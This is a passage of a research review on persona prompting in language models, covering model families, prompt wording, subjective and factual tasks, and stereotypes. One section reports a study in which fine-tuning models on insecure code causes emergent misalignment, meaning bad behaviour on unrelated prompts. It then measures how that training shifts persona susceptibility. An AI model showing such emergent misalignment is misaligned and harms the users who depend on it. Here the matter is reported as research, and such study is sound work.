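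Size may also have a different effect on other tasks. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that personas changed reasoning performance less in larger models. On an instruction-following test, personas had a large effect at every size. Unlike moral ratings, reasoning problems have correct answers, so these results need not conflict with a larger spread of moral ratings in larger models.

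The first version rescaled every score relative to the average of all the models, so adding or removing one model would have changed the scores of all the others. The revision gives the raw values, which are easier to compare across studies.

The model reported as least susceptible has also changed. It was GPT-5 Nano in the first version, but in the revised version it is Llama 4 Scout in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. Those two are tied, with scores of 0.667 ± 0.028 and 0.663 ± 0.039.

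In the first version, robustness and susceptibility had a weak positive correlation of 0.27 (0.41 without the Grok models), so noisier models were not more susceptible overall. The Claude models, for example, give nearly the same answer each time with one persona but quite different answers with different personas.

Like inter-persona agreement, susceptibility doesn't measure changes that all personas share. The models in the first version rated the loyalty questions 2.45 on average without a persona and 3.16 with one. Some of that increase may come from being asked to play any character at all.

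### Does post-training set one and pre-training the other?

Costa and colleagues infer from the contrast between the two measures that post-training determines robustness and pre-training determines susceptibility. Their comparison can't establish this, because models in a family share much of both kinds of training, so a family effect on robustness could come from either. The inconclusive test for susceptibility also isn't evidence that pre-training determines it.

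A more direct test is to measure the same model before and after further training. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5. They trained one copy of each model on code with security holes and another on secure code. Training on insecure code is known to cause bad behaviour on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. They then gave all the models the same moral questionnaire and 100 personas.

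Robustness fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. This supports the first half of the inference, since even harmless further training made the answers much noisier.

The evidence supports the second half less well. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility in all four models, by 37% to 112%, although their pre-training had not changed. Harmless training had smaller effects where Costa and Vicente give figures. Susceptibility rose by 1% on a personality questionnaire in GPT-4o after training on secure code, and fell by 2% and 13% in two Qwen models after training on good medical advice. Pre-training might therefore set a level of susceptibility that ordinary further training roughly preserves, but it doesn't fix that level permanently.

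After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. Extreme ratings spread the personas' averages apart even if the model draws cruder distinctions between them, which is how Costa and Vicente interpret the result. A rise in susceptibility here therefore doesn't mean that the models had become better at playing different people.

They also compared the models' distributions of ratings, pooled over all personas and questions, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The four original models differed from each other by about 0.25 bits on average, and from models trained on secure code by an average of 0.57 bits. So brief, harmless training changed the ratings more than switching between these models did. Family may matter less than a model's particular training, at least for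 this questionnaire.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that pre-training alone determines the size of persona effects. The researchers compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pre-trained, and a post-trained version. They changed one persona attribute at a time and measured the change in the log odds of the two possible answers (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). Using the probabilities directly avoids the noise of sampled answers.

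After post-training, the average persona effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair of base and post-trained models. Part of this could come from a general increase in confidence, since training that strengthens all of a model's preferences would also enlarge persona effects. Whatever the cause, the base model was a poor guide to how strongly the post-trained model would react to personas.

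### What families have in common

Persona effects in one model partly predict those in another. When Zhou and colleagues predicted one model's persona effects directly from another's, the squared error was typically 47% lower than if they had assumed no effect. The models evidently share some associations between kinds of people and answers.

The effects of post-training on those associations are harder to transfer between models. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first stage of post-training strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender on all three kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the pattern of strengthening and weakening in one pair of models could predict the effects of training in another pair. Even after they adjusted the pattern for the overall strength of the second pair's effects, it predicted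 worse than a single multiplier for all attributes in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit.

For several pairs, even a pattern estimated from their own data hardly improved on the single multiplier, so another family's pattern had little to predict. The result was clearest for OLMo-3, whose own pattern predicted new questions significantly better than any of the six borrowed ones. Someone who has measured the effect of a religious persona in one family, for example, can't assume it will be equally strong in another.

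*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used personas to predict people's answers to survey questions and found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models. With personas, both families did better on questions where people's answers vary a lot than on questions where they vary little, and without personas the reverse was true.

### Newer models

Some measurements include newer models than those in the moral questionnaire study, but they don't provide a new comparison of families. Zhou and colleagues tested a smaller version of Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3, than Costa and Vicente did. In the smaller version, a single multiplier described the effect of post-training fairly well, and using separate multipliers for each attribute and task improved predictions by only about one percentage point. Costa and Vicente also tested Qwen3.6. In their two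 newer Qwen models, three kinds of harmful advice raised susceptibility by only 4% to 16%, and several of the increases were small relative to their margins of error.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models to rate how likely a conclusion was, 30 times per item. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, gave almost exactly the same score every time. This agrees with the high robustness of the 2025 Claude models, though the task was different and the test apparently didn't involve personas. In a separate test with other models, the researchers used a different persona for each of the 30 answers, and the answers still varied less than people's did.

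Claude Opus 4.6 almost never returned a summary of its reasoning in that test. The researchers speculate that the model, or a system that handles requests to it, classified most of the items as too simple to need reasoning. That could partly explain its steadiness, because a long chain of thought gives random word choices more chances to lead to a different answer. The hate speech comparison fits this explanation. In the personas for which Yang and colleagues report lengths, Qwen3 wrote an average of 315 to 421 words of reasoning per post, GPT-OSS wrote 215 to 283 and Mistral wrote 47 to 65. The three models rank in the same order on the rough noise estimates above. Three models are too few to be sure, but some of the apparent difference between families may come from how much the models reason before they answer.

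## How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

Model families may also seem to differ because they respond to different wordings. Suppose one model takes on a persona only when told "You are a Hispanic woman", and another only when the prompt sets up an interview. A study that uses just one of these wordings will make the model that responds to it look easier to steer.

Something similar happened when Lutz and colleagues asked models to describe themselves as Hispanic people living in the United States. The prompts were in English, but some of the answers were not. The table gives the percentage of answers in another language for four of the five models, with the persona given as a plain description:

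| Format | OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Hispanic woman" | 72.2% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 8.3% |
| "Think of a Hispanic woman" | 98.8% | 3.8% | 69.5% | 2.8% |
| Interview | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.6% |

With the "You are" prompt format, OLMo-2-32B switched language almost nine times as often as Llama-3.1-8B. With the interview format, Llama-3.1-8B was the only one of the four models that switched at all. Lutz and colleagues count language switching as a stereotype, so either model could appear more stereotyped, depending on the format.

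### Nine ways to describe the same person

Their nine prompt types combine the three formats in the table with three ways of signalling the group: a plain description, labelled attributes ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). In the interview format, the model continues a conversation in which the interviewee has already said who they are. Of the 47 papers the researchers sampled, 30 used prompts telling the model that it was the person, only 4 used an interview, and only 4 used names.

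Lutz and colleagues tested each type in two phrasings on five models from 2024 and early 2025. The 15 personas combined five ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (women, men and nonbinary people). The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios and answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The survey task used only 8 personas because the human data did not cover Middle Eastern or nonbinary respondents.

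For the two writing tasks, the researchers wanted the groups' answers to look alike, since there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart by race and gender alone. They counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a white or male reference group, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "petite" for Asian women. They also trained a classifier to guess the group from the text and measured how varied the answers were within each group. Nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas generally had more marked words and less varied answers.

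Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models and made the models look more alike. The researchers used a regression to estimate how unevenly marked words were spread across the groups, measured as a standard deviation. For self-descriptions written under "You are" and a plain description, the estimates were 24.7 words for Gemma-3-27B and 6.9 for OLMo-2-7B. With a name and an interview, they fell to 3.3 and 0.8, removing most of the gap between the two models. These figures are approximate because the regression adds the effects of the two changes.

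Two changes of wording had no significant effect on the same measure. Replacing "You are" with "Think of" changed it by less than one word in every model, and the second phrasing changed it by at most one word.

Fewer stereotypes could also mean that the persona had little effect on the output. A surname is a weak clue to someone's ethnicity, and models sometimes infer the wrong background from it. When given "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to signal a Black American, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris. A prompt that fails to convey the group will produce few marked words, so it will score well on this measure.

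The survey task offers a check, because the groups' answers there should differ in the same ways as real people's. Lutz and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human group's, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it moves along the answer scale. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. For OLMo-2-7B, the best model, the interview reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the group openly. With names, the distance was 0.14 in every format. So for this model the interview seems to have made the persona somewhat more accurate, while names only made it less stereotyped.

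The smaller models did better. OLMo-2-7B had the best results overall, while Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had the worst on marked words and variety. On the survey, these two larger models were further from people's answers than random answers were, partly because of overconfidence. Llama-3.3-70B was good at identifying the majority opinion, but it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases.

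A model can score worse on this measure by putting all its probability on one answer, even if that answer is the most common one. For example, if people split 50%, 30% and 20% over a three-point scale, a model that puts all its probability on the first answer is 0.7 steps away from their distribution. A model that spreads its probability evenly is only 0.3 steps away, though it uses no information about the group. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models have less information about the groups. Also, only two of the three families had a larger and a smaller model to compare, and the two Llama models came from different releases.

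### Rewording the instruction

Beck and colleagues tested what happens when the persona stays the same and only the instruction changes. They used two of their models, InstructGPT and the larger OPT-IML, and compared the original prompt with a paraphrase and with a version that had no instruction, only the profile and the text. They did the same without a persona. The table gives the average share of labels that changed across the seven datasets, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

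| Change to the prompt | InstructGPT | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, no persona | 9% (2–19%) | 13% (6–24%) |
| Paraphrase, with persona | 8% (2–14%) | 15% (8–35%) |
| Instruction removed, no persona | 26% (10–45%) | 45% (20–91%) |
| Instruction removed, with persona | 20% (8–40%) | 37% (10–95%) |

The 95% figure comes from tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Without an instruction, the prompt no longer specified what to judge, so this is closer to removing the task than to rewording it. The paraphrase better shows the effect of ordinary rewording. It changed up to 35% of OPT-IML's labels, on a sentiment dataset with five possible labels. OPT-IML's labels did not vary between runs, so the wording must have caused these changes.

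Personas did not make the labels much more sensitive to changes in the prompt. The paraphrase changed about as many labels with a persona as without one. In 12 of the 14 comparisons, removing the instruction changed fewer labels when the prompt included a persona.

Paraphrasing a prompt that has no persona also gives a rough baseline for judging persona effects. For each dataset, Beck and colleagues list the attribute, or combination of attributes, that changed the most labels. With InstructGPT, these changed 15% of labels on average, compared with 9% for a paraphrase of the no-persona prompt. On one of the toxicity datasets, the paraphrase changed slightly more labels (19%) than the most influential attribute did (17%). Rewording alone could therefore account for a good part of the apparent persona effect in this model.

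### Being a member of a group or predicting its judgement

A prompt can ask what the model would say as a woman, or what it thinks women would say. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) compared these approaches on hate speech, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Nemo 12B and Qwen 3 14B. The comments it used came from a dataset that records each annotator's gender, race, religion, ideology and sexuality.

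In the first condition, the prompt told the model to adopt an identity and judge the comment from its own experience. In the second, which Piot and Parapar call vicarious prompting, the model adopted the same identity but predicted whether another group would consider the comment hateful. For example, a model playing a man predicted women's judgements. In both conditions, the researchers compared the model's labels with the other group's majority label using Cohen's kappa, which can be read like alpha.

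These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Identity adopted | Group it is compared with | Own judgement | Predicted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Women | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Woman | Men | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| White | Black | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Black | White | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Christian | Atheist | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Atheist | Christian | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Liberal | Conservative | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 0.17 | 0.46 |
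| Straight | Gay | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Gay | Straight | 0.34 | 0.43 |

A man's own judgement may differ from women's, so asking the model about women directly should produce some gain. But real men and women in this dataset agreed at 0.65 on the comments both had labelled, so the values near zero in the third column are much too low. The table also doesn't compare the two most obvious alternatives, answering as a woman and predicting what women would say. Agreement with the majority of all annotators gives an indirect comparison. It was 0.04 when Llama answered as a woman and 0.37 when it played a man predicting women's answers.

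It is less clear that Llama had learned anything specific about each group. Its agreement with the majority of all annotators rose almost as much as its agreement with the particular group. Its predictions also hardly differed by group: those for men and women agreed with each other at 0.86, compared with 0.65 for real men and women. Perhaps the instruction to adopt an identity had disrupted Llama's ordinary judgement of what people find hateful, and asking for a prediction restored it. Piot and Parapar warn that agreement above the human level may mean that the model understates real differences between groups.

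The method had no comparable effect on the other two models. Nemo's agreement with the human groups was slightly below zero in every comparison, whichever question it answered, and Qwen 3's stayed between −0.07 and 0.15. Nemo's personas did agree with each other about as much as the human groups did on four of the five attributes, which Piot and Parapar count in its favour. But reproducing the human level of disagreement has little value if Nemo's labels match people's no better than chance.

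The wording of the identity mattered even more. In a further test on gender, Piot and Parapar gave Llama 3.1 8B three versions of the same male and female personas. Agreement between the two personas was 0.26 with a bare instruction to adopt the identity, 0.58 when the prompt described the identity as a central part of the person's lived experience, and 0.94 with a longer biography about encountering demeaning language. Across the three models, agreement with the bare instruction had ranged from 0.14 to 0.68, so rewording the persona changed agreement more in this one model than switching between models did. Repeated runs of the bare version varied by only about 0.015.

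The benefit of asking for a prediction shrank with the second version and became a loss with the biography, of 0.19 and 0.33 in the two directions. It also disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The striking results for Llama 3.1 therefore come from a small model with a very short persona prompt, and they don't show that asking models to predict generally works better than asking them to role-play.

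Lutz and colleagues found little difference between "You are" and "Think of". The large gains from vicarious prompting in Llama 3.1 are compatible with this finding because vicarious prompting changes more than the grammatical person. It also involves two identities, an instruction to the model not to give its own opinion, and a question about a group rather than an individual. Any of these could explain the gains.

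### Placement and long conversations

Chat models usually distinguish between a system message, which a developer places before the conversation, and user messages. Yang and colleagues put their personas in the user message because the models' written reasoning suggested that they played the persona better that way, but they give no figures. Lutz and colleagues also used the user message, though they expected the system message to make models, especially Gemma-3-27B, less likely to drop the persona and answer as an AI assistant. The best placement may well differ between models, so using the same placement for all of them could favour some.

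A persona can also fade over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues put eight personas in the system message and followed them through conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 lines. The personas were fictional characters, such as the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott, so the rates of fading may not carry over to demographic personas.

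Half of the conversations were interviews about the character, and the other half were ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from start to end, and added the same test questions at each point. Another language model scored the answers. As a check, one of the researchers rated 250 items and agreed with the model's scores at a kappa of 0.65.

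The characters' style, knowledge and consistency all declined as the conversations went on, and faster when the user made ordinary requests. The answers became more like those of the same model without a persona, rather than erratic, and by the end the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The conversations fitted comfortably within the length that each model can process, so the persona description was still part of the input. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation weakens the description's influence.

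Labelling posts resembles a series of ordinary requests, so if a researcher gives a model hundreds of posts in one conversation, the later labels may be closer to the baseline than the earlier ones. The model would then seem harder to steer than it is, and this might affect a smaller model more than a larger one.

### Controls for a fair comparison

To compare how steerable models are, researchers would need to test each model with several prompt formats, including at least "You are" and an interview, and report the results for each format separately, because an average could hide a reversal like the one in the language-switching results. If one model responds more strongly in every format, the difference probably lies in the models. If the models' ranking changes with the format, the study has mostly measured which wording suits which model. Researchers could also choose the best format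 for each model on one set of items and then compare the models on another, which would show how far each can be steered when the prompt suits it.

Paraphrasing the no-persona prompt also shows how many labels change through wording alone, and repeating it exactly shows how many change through noise. A placebo persona, which keeps all the role-playing instructions but says almost nothing about the person, would help too. Comparing a real persona with this placebo gives a better estimate of the description's effect than comparing it with a bare question.

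Each item should start a new conversation, and the persona should appear in the same place for every model. Ideally, a second run would put the persona somewhere else. The models' labels also have to agree with human labels better than chance before anyone interprets the differences between personas. Nemo and Qwen 3 would have failed this check with the prompts Piot and Parapar used.

Testing a persona prompt in several formats is fairly cheap, at least for models of this size. Yang and colleagues paid about $32 to run all three of their tasks on GPT-OSS and about $30 on Qwen3. At those prices, repeating the whole experiment in nine formats would have cost less than $300 per model.

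## Why do personas matter more on subjective tasks?

Even with the same model and wording, a persona changes more answers on some tasks than on others. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that answers differed more between personas on hate speech than on commonsense questions or film reviews. One explanation is based on how sure the model is of its answer without a persona.

A model gives each possible label a probability. If a post could be either banter or an insult, two labels may be almost equally likely, so a persona that shifts the probabilities slightly can change which label ranks first. A persona has little effect on the label for a review that calls a film dull and overlong, because nearly all the probability already goes to "negative".

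Suppose a model without a persona labels posts as "normal" or "offensive", and gives "normal" a 95% probability for one post and 55% for another. If a persona halves the odds of "normal" for both, the first post's odds fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, so "normal" still has a probability of about 90%. The second post's odds fall from 1.22:1 to 0.61:1, so the probability of "normal" drops to about 38% and the label changes to "offensive". To change the first post's label, the persona would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 19.

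A persona will also influence a model's answers more on subjective tasks. A model may have learned a lot about how religious and secular readers differ in their reactions to jokes about priests, but it has no such difference to learn about the boiling point of water.

A model's probabilities also don't always reflect how much people disagree. In the survey test by Lutz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B often gave one answer a probability above 0.999. If a persona halved odds of 999 to 1, the probability would still be 0.998, so such a model can be hard to move even on a question that divides people. Conversely, a model that hasn't learned the answer to a hard factual question can give several answers similar probabilities, even if nobody disputes the correct one.

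### Disagreement has to follow the attribute

A persona can change a model's label without making it more accurate. Suppose 50 women and 50 men label two posts. On post A, 45 of the women and 5 of the men choose "offensive", and on post B, 25 of each do. Both posts split the panel evenly, so they are equally subjective, but knowing that an annotator is a woman raises the chance of guessing her label correctly from 50% to 90% on post A and leaves it at 50% on post B. A persona might still change the model's label on post B, but either label would match only half the women's.

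Hu and Collier measured how far real answers follow personal attributes. They took ten labelling tasks for which the individual ratings and some facts about each annotator were available, and fitted a regression of this form:

rating of text i by person j = constant + effect of j's attributes + effect of text i + remainder

The share of the total variance that comes from the attributes is called the marginal R². Adding the share that comes from the text gives the conditional R². These are the results for five of the tasks and, for comparison, for how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election:

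| Task | Text | Personal attributes | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 24% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Social acceptability of actions | 34% | 9.7% | 57% |
| Irony in online replies | 20% | 9.1% | 71% |
| Social bias in posts | 73% | 3.1% | 24% |
| Politeness of emails | 44% | 1.4% | 55% |
| Presidential vote | none | 71.9% | 28% |

Personal attributes explained less than 10% of the variance in nine of the ten tasks, and as little as 0.5% in one. Even explaining 10% reduces the typical size of a prediction error by only about 5%.

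These percentages slightly understate the role of personas, since the total includes differences between texts, which no description of a reader could explain. If we take out the text's share first, the attributes account for about 15% of the remaining variance for social acceptability, 14% for toxicity and 3% for politeness. None of the ten tasks goes above 15%. So most disagreement between people reading the same text has some other source, such as personal experience, moral beliefs the datasets didn't record, or carelessness.

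The regression may miss some effects because it can't represent combinations, such as an effect of age that exists only among women. On the other hand, the toxicity data included not only demographics but also how serious a problem annotators considered toxic comments to be, and few persona prompts give the model information so closely related to the task.

Hu and Collier then gave the annotators' profiles to six large models from 2023 and asked them to predict each person's rating, using 600 ratings from each of four datasets. On the toxicity comments, the profiles reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. But the predictions explained a slightly smaller share of the variance in human ratings, down by 0.01. That share doesn't depend on whether a model is too harsh or too mild overall, so the profiles seem to have corrected the general level of the ratings without helping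 the models tell annotators apart. The gains from reduced over-flagging in the hate speech comparison looked similar.

GPT-4, the most accurate of the six models, had slightly larger errors with profiles on all three rating tasks and improved only on irony. Llama-2-70b without chat tuning gained the most. On another toxicity dataset, the share of variance its predictions explained rose from 17% to 40%. The annotators' attributes explained only about 3%, so most of that gain can't have come from information about the annotators. Perhaps the extra text better indicated what kind of answer should follow.

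Personas helped most on texts where annotators often disagreed but by small amounts, with ratings such as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They helped less where ratings ran from 0 to 4. This fits the idea that personas matter most when the choice between ratings is close, since an effect that moves a rating by one step may be far too weak to move it by four. However, errors also fell significantly on texts where annotators mostly agreed, which again suggests a general shift in the ratings.

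The results were much better on survey questions. Hu and Collier chose 21 questions from a large 2012 American election survey, on subjects such as same-sex marriage and the president's handling of the economy, and had models predict the answers of 600 respondents from their profiles. For each question, they compared the share of variance explained by a regression fitted to the respondents' answers with the share explained by the model's predictions. The two shares tended to rise together. Tulu-2-dpo-70b, a version of Llama-2 trained on preferences, captured 81% of what the regression could explain, though it was given none of the answers.

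The 81% is a share of the variance that the regression explains, not of all the variation among people. On a question where the regression explains 60% of the variance, 81% of that is about 49% of the total. Other large post-trained models came close to 81%, while models with 7 or 13 billion parameters did much worse. The models' training data probably included a lot of writing about American voters, so the result may not carry over to less studied populations.

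When the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance among people, the models' predictions often explained none of it. Nearly all the labelling tasks fall in that range. This could also be why personas barely changed the answers to commonsense questions in Yang and colleagues' comparison, although people disagreed about most of those questions. If the disagreement had little to do with age, gender or ethnicity, the models would have had few associations to use.

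### Contested datasets and contested texts

If disagreement matters, personas should help more on datasets where annotators agree less. Beck and colleagues report a slight trend in this direction. The table lists annotator agreement and the percentage-point change in accuracy against the official labels when the prompt included personas.

| Dataset | Human agreement (alpha) | InstructGPT | OPT-IML |
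|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.11 | +3 | +8 |
| Toxicity, online forums | 0.13 | +3 | +5 |
| Hate speech, Gab posts | 0.25 | 0 | +5 |
| Stance on global warming | 0.33 | −3 | −5 |
| Toxicity, news comments | 0.46 | +3 | +6 |
| Stance of tweets | 0.58 | −1 | −2 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.59 | −1 | +2 |

Accuracy rose on the two datasets with the least agreement, but it fell on the global warming articles despite fairly low agreement and rose on the news comments despite higher agreement. Averaging the two models gives a rank correlation of 0.57 between low agreement and accuracy gains. With only seven datasets, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

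The type of task fits the results at least as well. Persona prompts improved results on both toxicity datasets but worsened them on both stance datasets. Judging toxicity depends partly on the reader's own reaction, whereas judging stance means working out what the writer thinks, so the reader's identity should matter less for stance. Toxicity is also a more sensitive subject than most, but these seven datasets are too few to show whether sensitivity has an effect of its own.

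Some of the gains must have another cause, because the profiles used for the news comments described people who had labelled a different dataset. Beck and colleagues also took a majority vote over five profiles, which can remove some of a model's mistakes whatever the profiles contain.

For single texts, the link with disagreement almost disappears. Beck and colleagues compared how much annotators disagreed about a text with how much a model's labels for it varied across profiles, and found a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.07. This means that, leaving ties aside, when annotators disagree more about one text than another, the model's labels also vary more for that text in roughly 53 or 54 cases out of 100. The correlation is statistically significant but of little use for predicting which texts a persona will affect.

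We would expect a weak correlation if models and people are unsure about different texts. Personas also changed the labels of short texts more often than those of long ones, which supports the close-choice explanation more directly. A short text usually gives a model less evidence, which may leave more labels plausible.

### Factual questions

Personas generally do little to improve accuracy on questions with agreed answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in subjects such as law, medicine and physics. The personas were mostly occupations, along with social roles such as mother and friend. A later revision covers nine open models, including versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5.

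Across the models, no persona did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Using a persona from the question's field, such as a lawyer for questions about law, raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points compared with using one from another field.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's answers change. If a persona corrects 5% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong, a tenth of them have changed with no effect on accuracy. Something like this probably happened in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results, but their methods for picking a persona in advance did little better than choosing at random.

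The after-the-fact gain is partly due to chance. If each of the 162 personas had an independent 5% chance of producing the right answer to a question, at least one would almost certainly produce it. Still, the pattern makes sense for a model that has no reliable answer. Several answers may be about equally likely, so a few extra words can change which one the model gives, but the persona contains no information about which is correct.

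Studies of subjective tasks often report prediction change, which counts every changed answer, while studies of factual tasks usually report accuracy, in which improvements and mistakes cancel out. This difference in metrics may explain part of the apparent difference in how much personas matter on the two kinds of task. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring inter-persona agreement on all three of their tasks.

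Newer studies have focused on expert personas, which at least have a plausible connection to the question. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert.

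The best results came from Llama-3.1-70B with personas tailored to each question, such as an expert in ancient history. These personas improved its performance on 37% of the tasks and significantly worsened it on none. But Gemma-2-27B, given even narrower experts, got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

The tailored personas may also have given hints, because another model wrote them after seeing the question. Telling a model that it is an expert in the properties of the ceiling function, for example, suggests how to approach the problem. Personas that the researchers wrote by hand for a whole task, such as "expert in math", had no significant effect on average.

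*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer losses. In its main MMLU test, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost very different amounts of accuracy. When the persona matched the subject, Mistral-7B lost 1.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.7, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model that had only become less sure of its facts shouldn't do worse than guessing. Llama may have stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program recognised, in which case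 the drop would be weak evidence of what the model could recall.

The study appeared in March 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier. None of these three studies measured factual accuracy on a leading 2026 model.

### Open-ended tasks

A request for a travel plan or a clinical guideline has many acceptable answers, so a persona can affect the result more. Hu and colleagues also tested expert personas on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories. Another language model scored the answers out of 10. In the main test, long expert personas raised scores in five categories, including extracting information from a text (+0.65) and science and technology (+0.60), but lowered scores in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10).

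Several of these changes are no larger than the reported margins of error for individual categories, which are often around half a point. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Expert personas lowered Mistral-7B's scores in all eight categories, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used newer models and more realistic requests. They searched logs of real conversations for ones in which a user had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist, and asked for something substantial. They wrote two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns.

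A large Qwen3.5 model scored the answers against a checklist written for each task. One of the scores was for expert depth, meaning reasoning beyond a generic explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate program checked whether each answer met the constraints. The table gives the changes that came with the persona:

| Model | Expert depth | Answers meeting all constraints (percentage points) |
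|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four sizes) | +0.92 to +0.99 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | −20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −17 |

The changes in expert depth for Llama and Claude were not significant. For the other models, the gain seems not to be just an artifact of the scoring. It remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, and judges from three other model families also found an overall improvement in a sample of 200 pairs. Three human annotators agreed with the original judge about as well as they agreed with each other.

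Deeper answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The original judge also found the answers more accurate in most models, but some of the other judges found the opposite. Personas also tended to increase the number of specific details, such as statistics and names of institutions, that nothing in the conversation supported. This increase disappeared after the adjustment for length, so it may simply be due to the answers being longer and more elaborate.

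The drop in meeting constraints is harder to explain by close choices. An instruction to write exactly eight sentences leaves no room for opinion, yet personas affected compliance with such instructions more than they affected answers to most factual questions. Adjusting for length made almost no difference to the drop. It probably occurs because a persona can influence many of the hundreds of small choices in an answer. For example, a model writing a guideline as a cardiologist may use commas because cardiologists usually do, and a single comma breaks a rule against them. Consistent with this explanation, the losses were concentrated in constraints on the answer's content rather than its outer format.

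The eight models met all the constraints in 75% to 89% of answers without personas, but in only 52% to 60% with them. The scores with personas are so similar across such different models that something about the rewritten prompts, such as the position of the constraints, might have caused part of the drop. However, *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* also found large persona effects on an instruction-following test.

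### Irrelevant details and stereotypes

Personas can also affect objective tasks through details that should make no difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned their nine models a name, such as Gustavo or Fatima, or a favourite colour. These details significantly affected accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points.

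These figures describe the worst of 12 names or 6 colours on each task, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical name or colour. If names had no real effect, but each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse than the baseline, at least one of 12 independent names would look worse on 26% of tasks. For 6 colours, it would be 14%, the same as the lowest rate in the study. But the highest rates are well above what chance would produce, and names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly when the researchers averaged over models and tasks.

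Changing a persona's relevant attributes had small average effects on accuracy. Each step up in education, on a six-level scale from uneducated to graduate, added 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, an "uneducated" persona would do about 3 points worse than a college-educated one. Real people's schooling would surely make a bigger difference on questions about university physics, so the models barely imitated what such people know. Moving the persona's expertise from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added 0.2 points.

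Gender stereotypes also had little effect on accuracy in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Masculine roles such as father did slightly better than feminine ones such as mother, and gender-neutral roles did slightly better than both. For occupations, the proportion of men in the job had no significant effect (p = 0.56).

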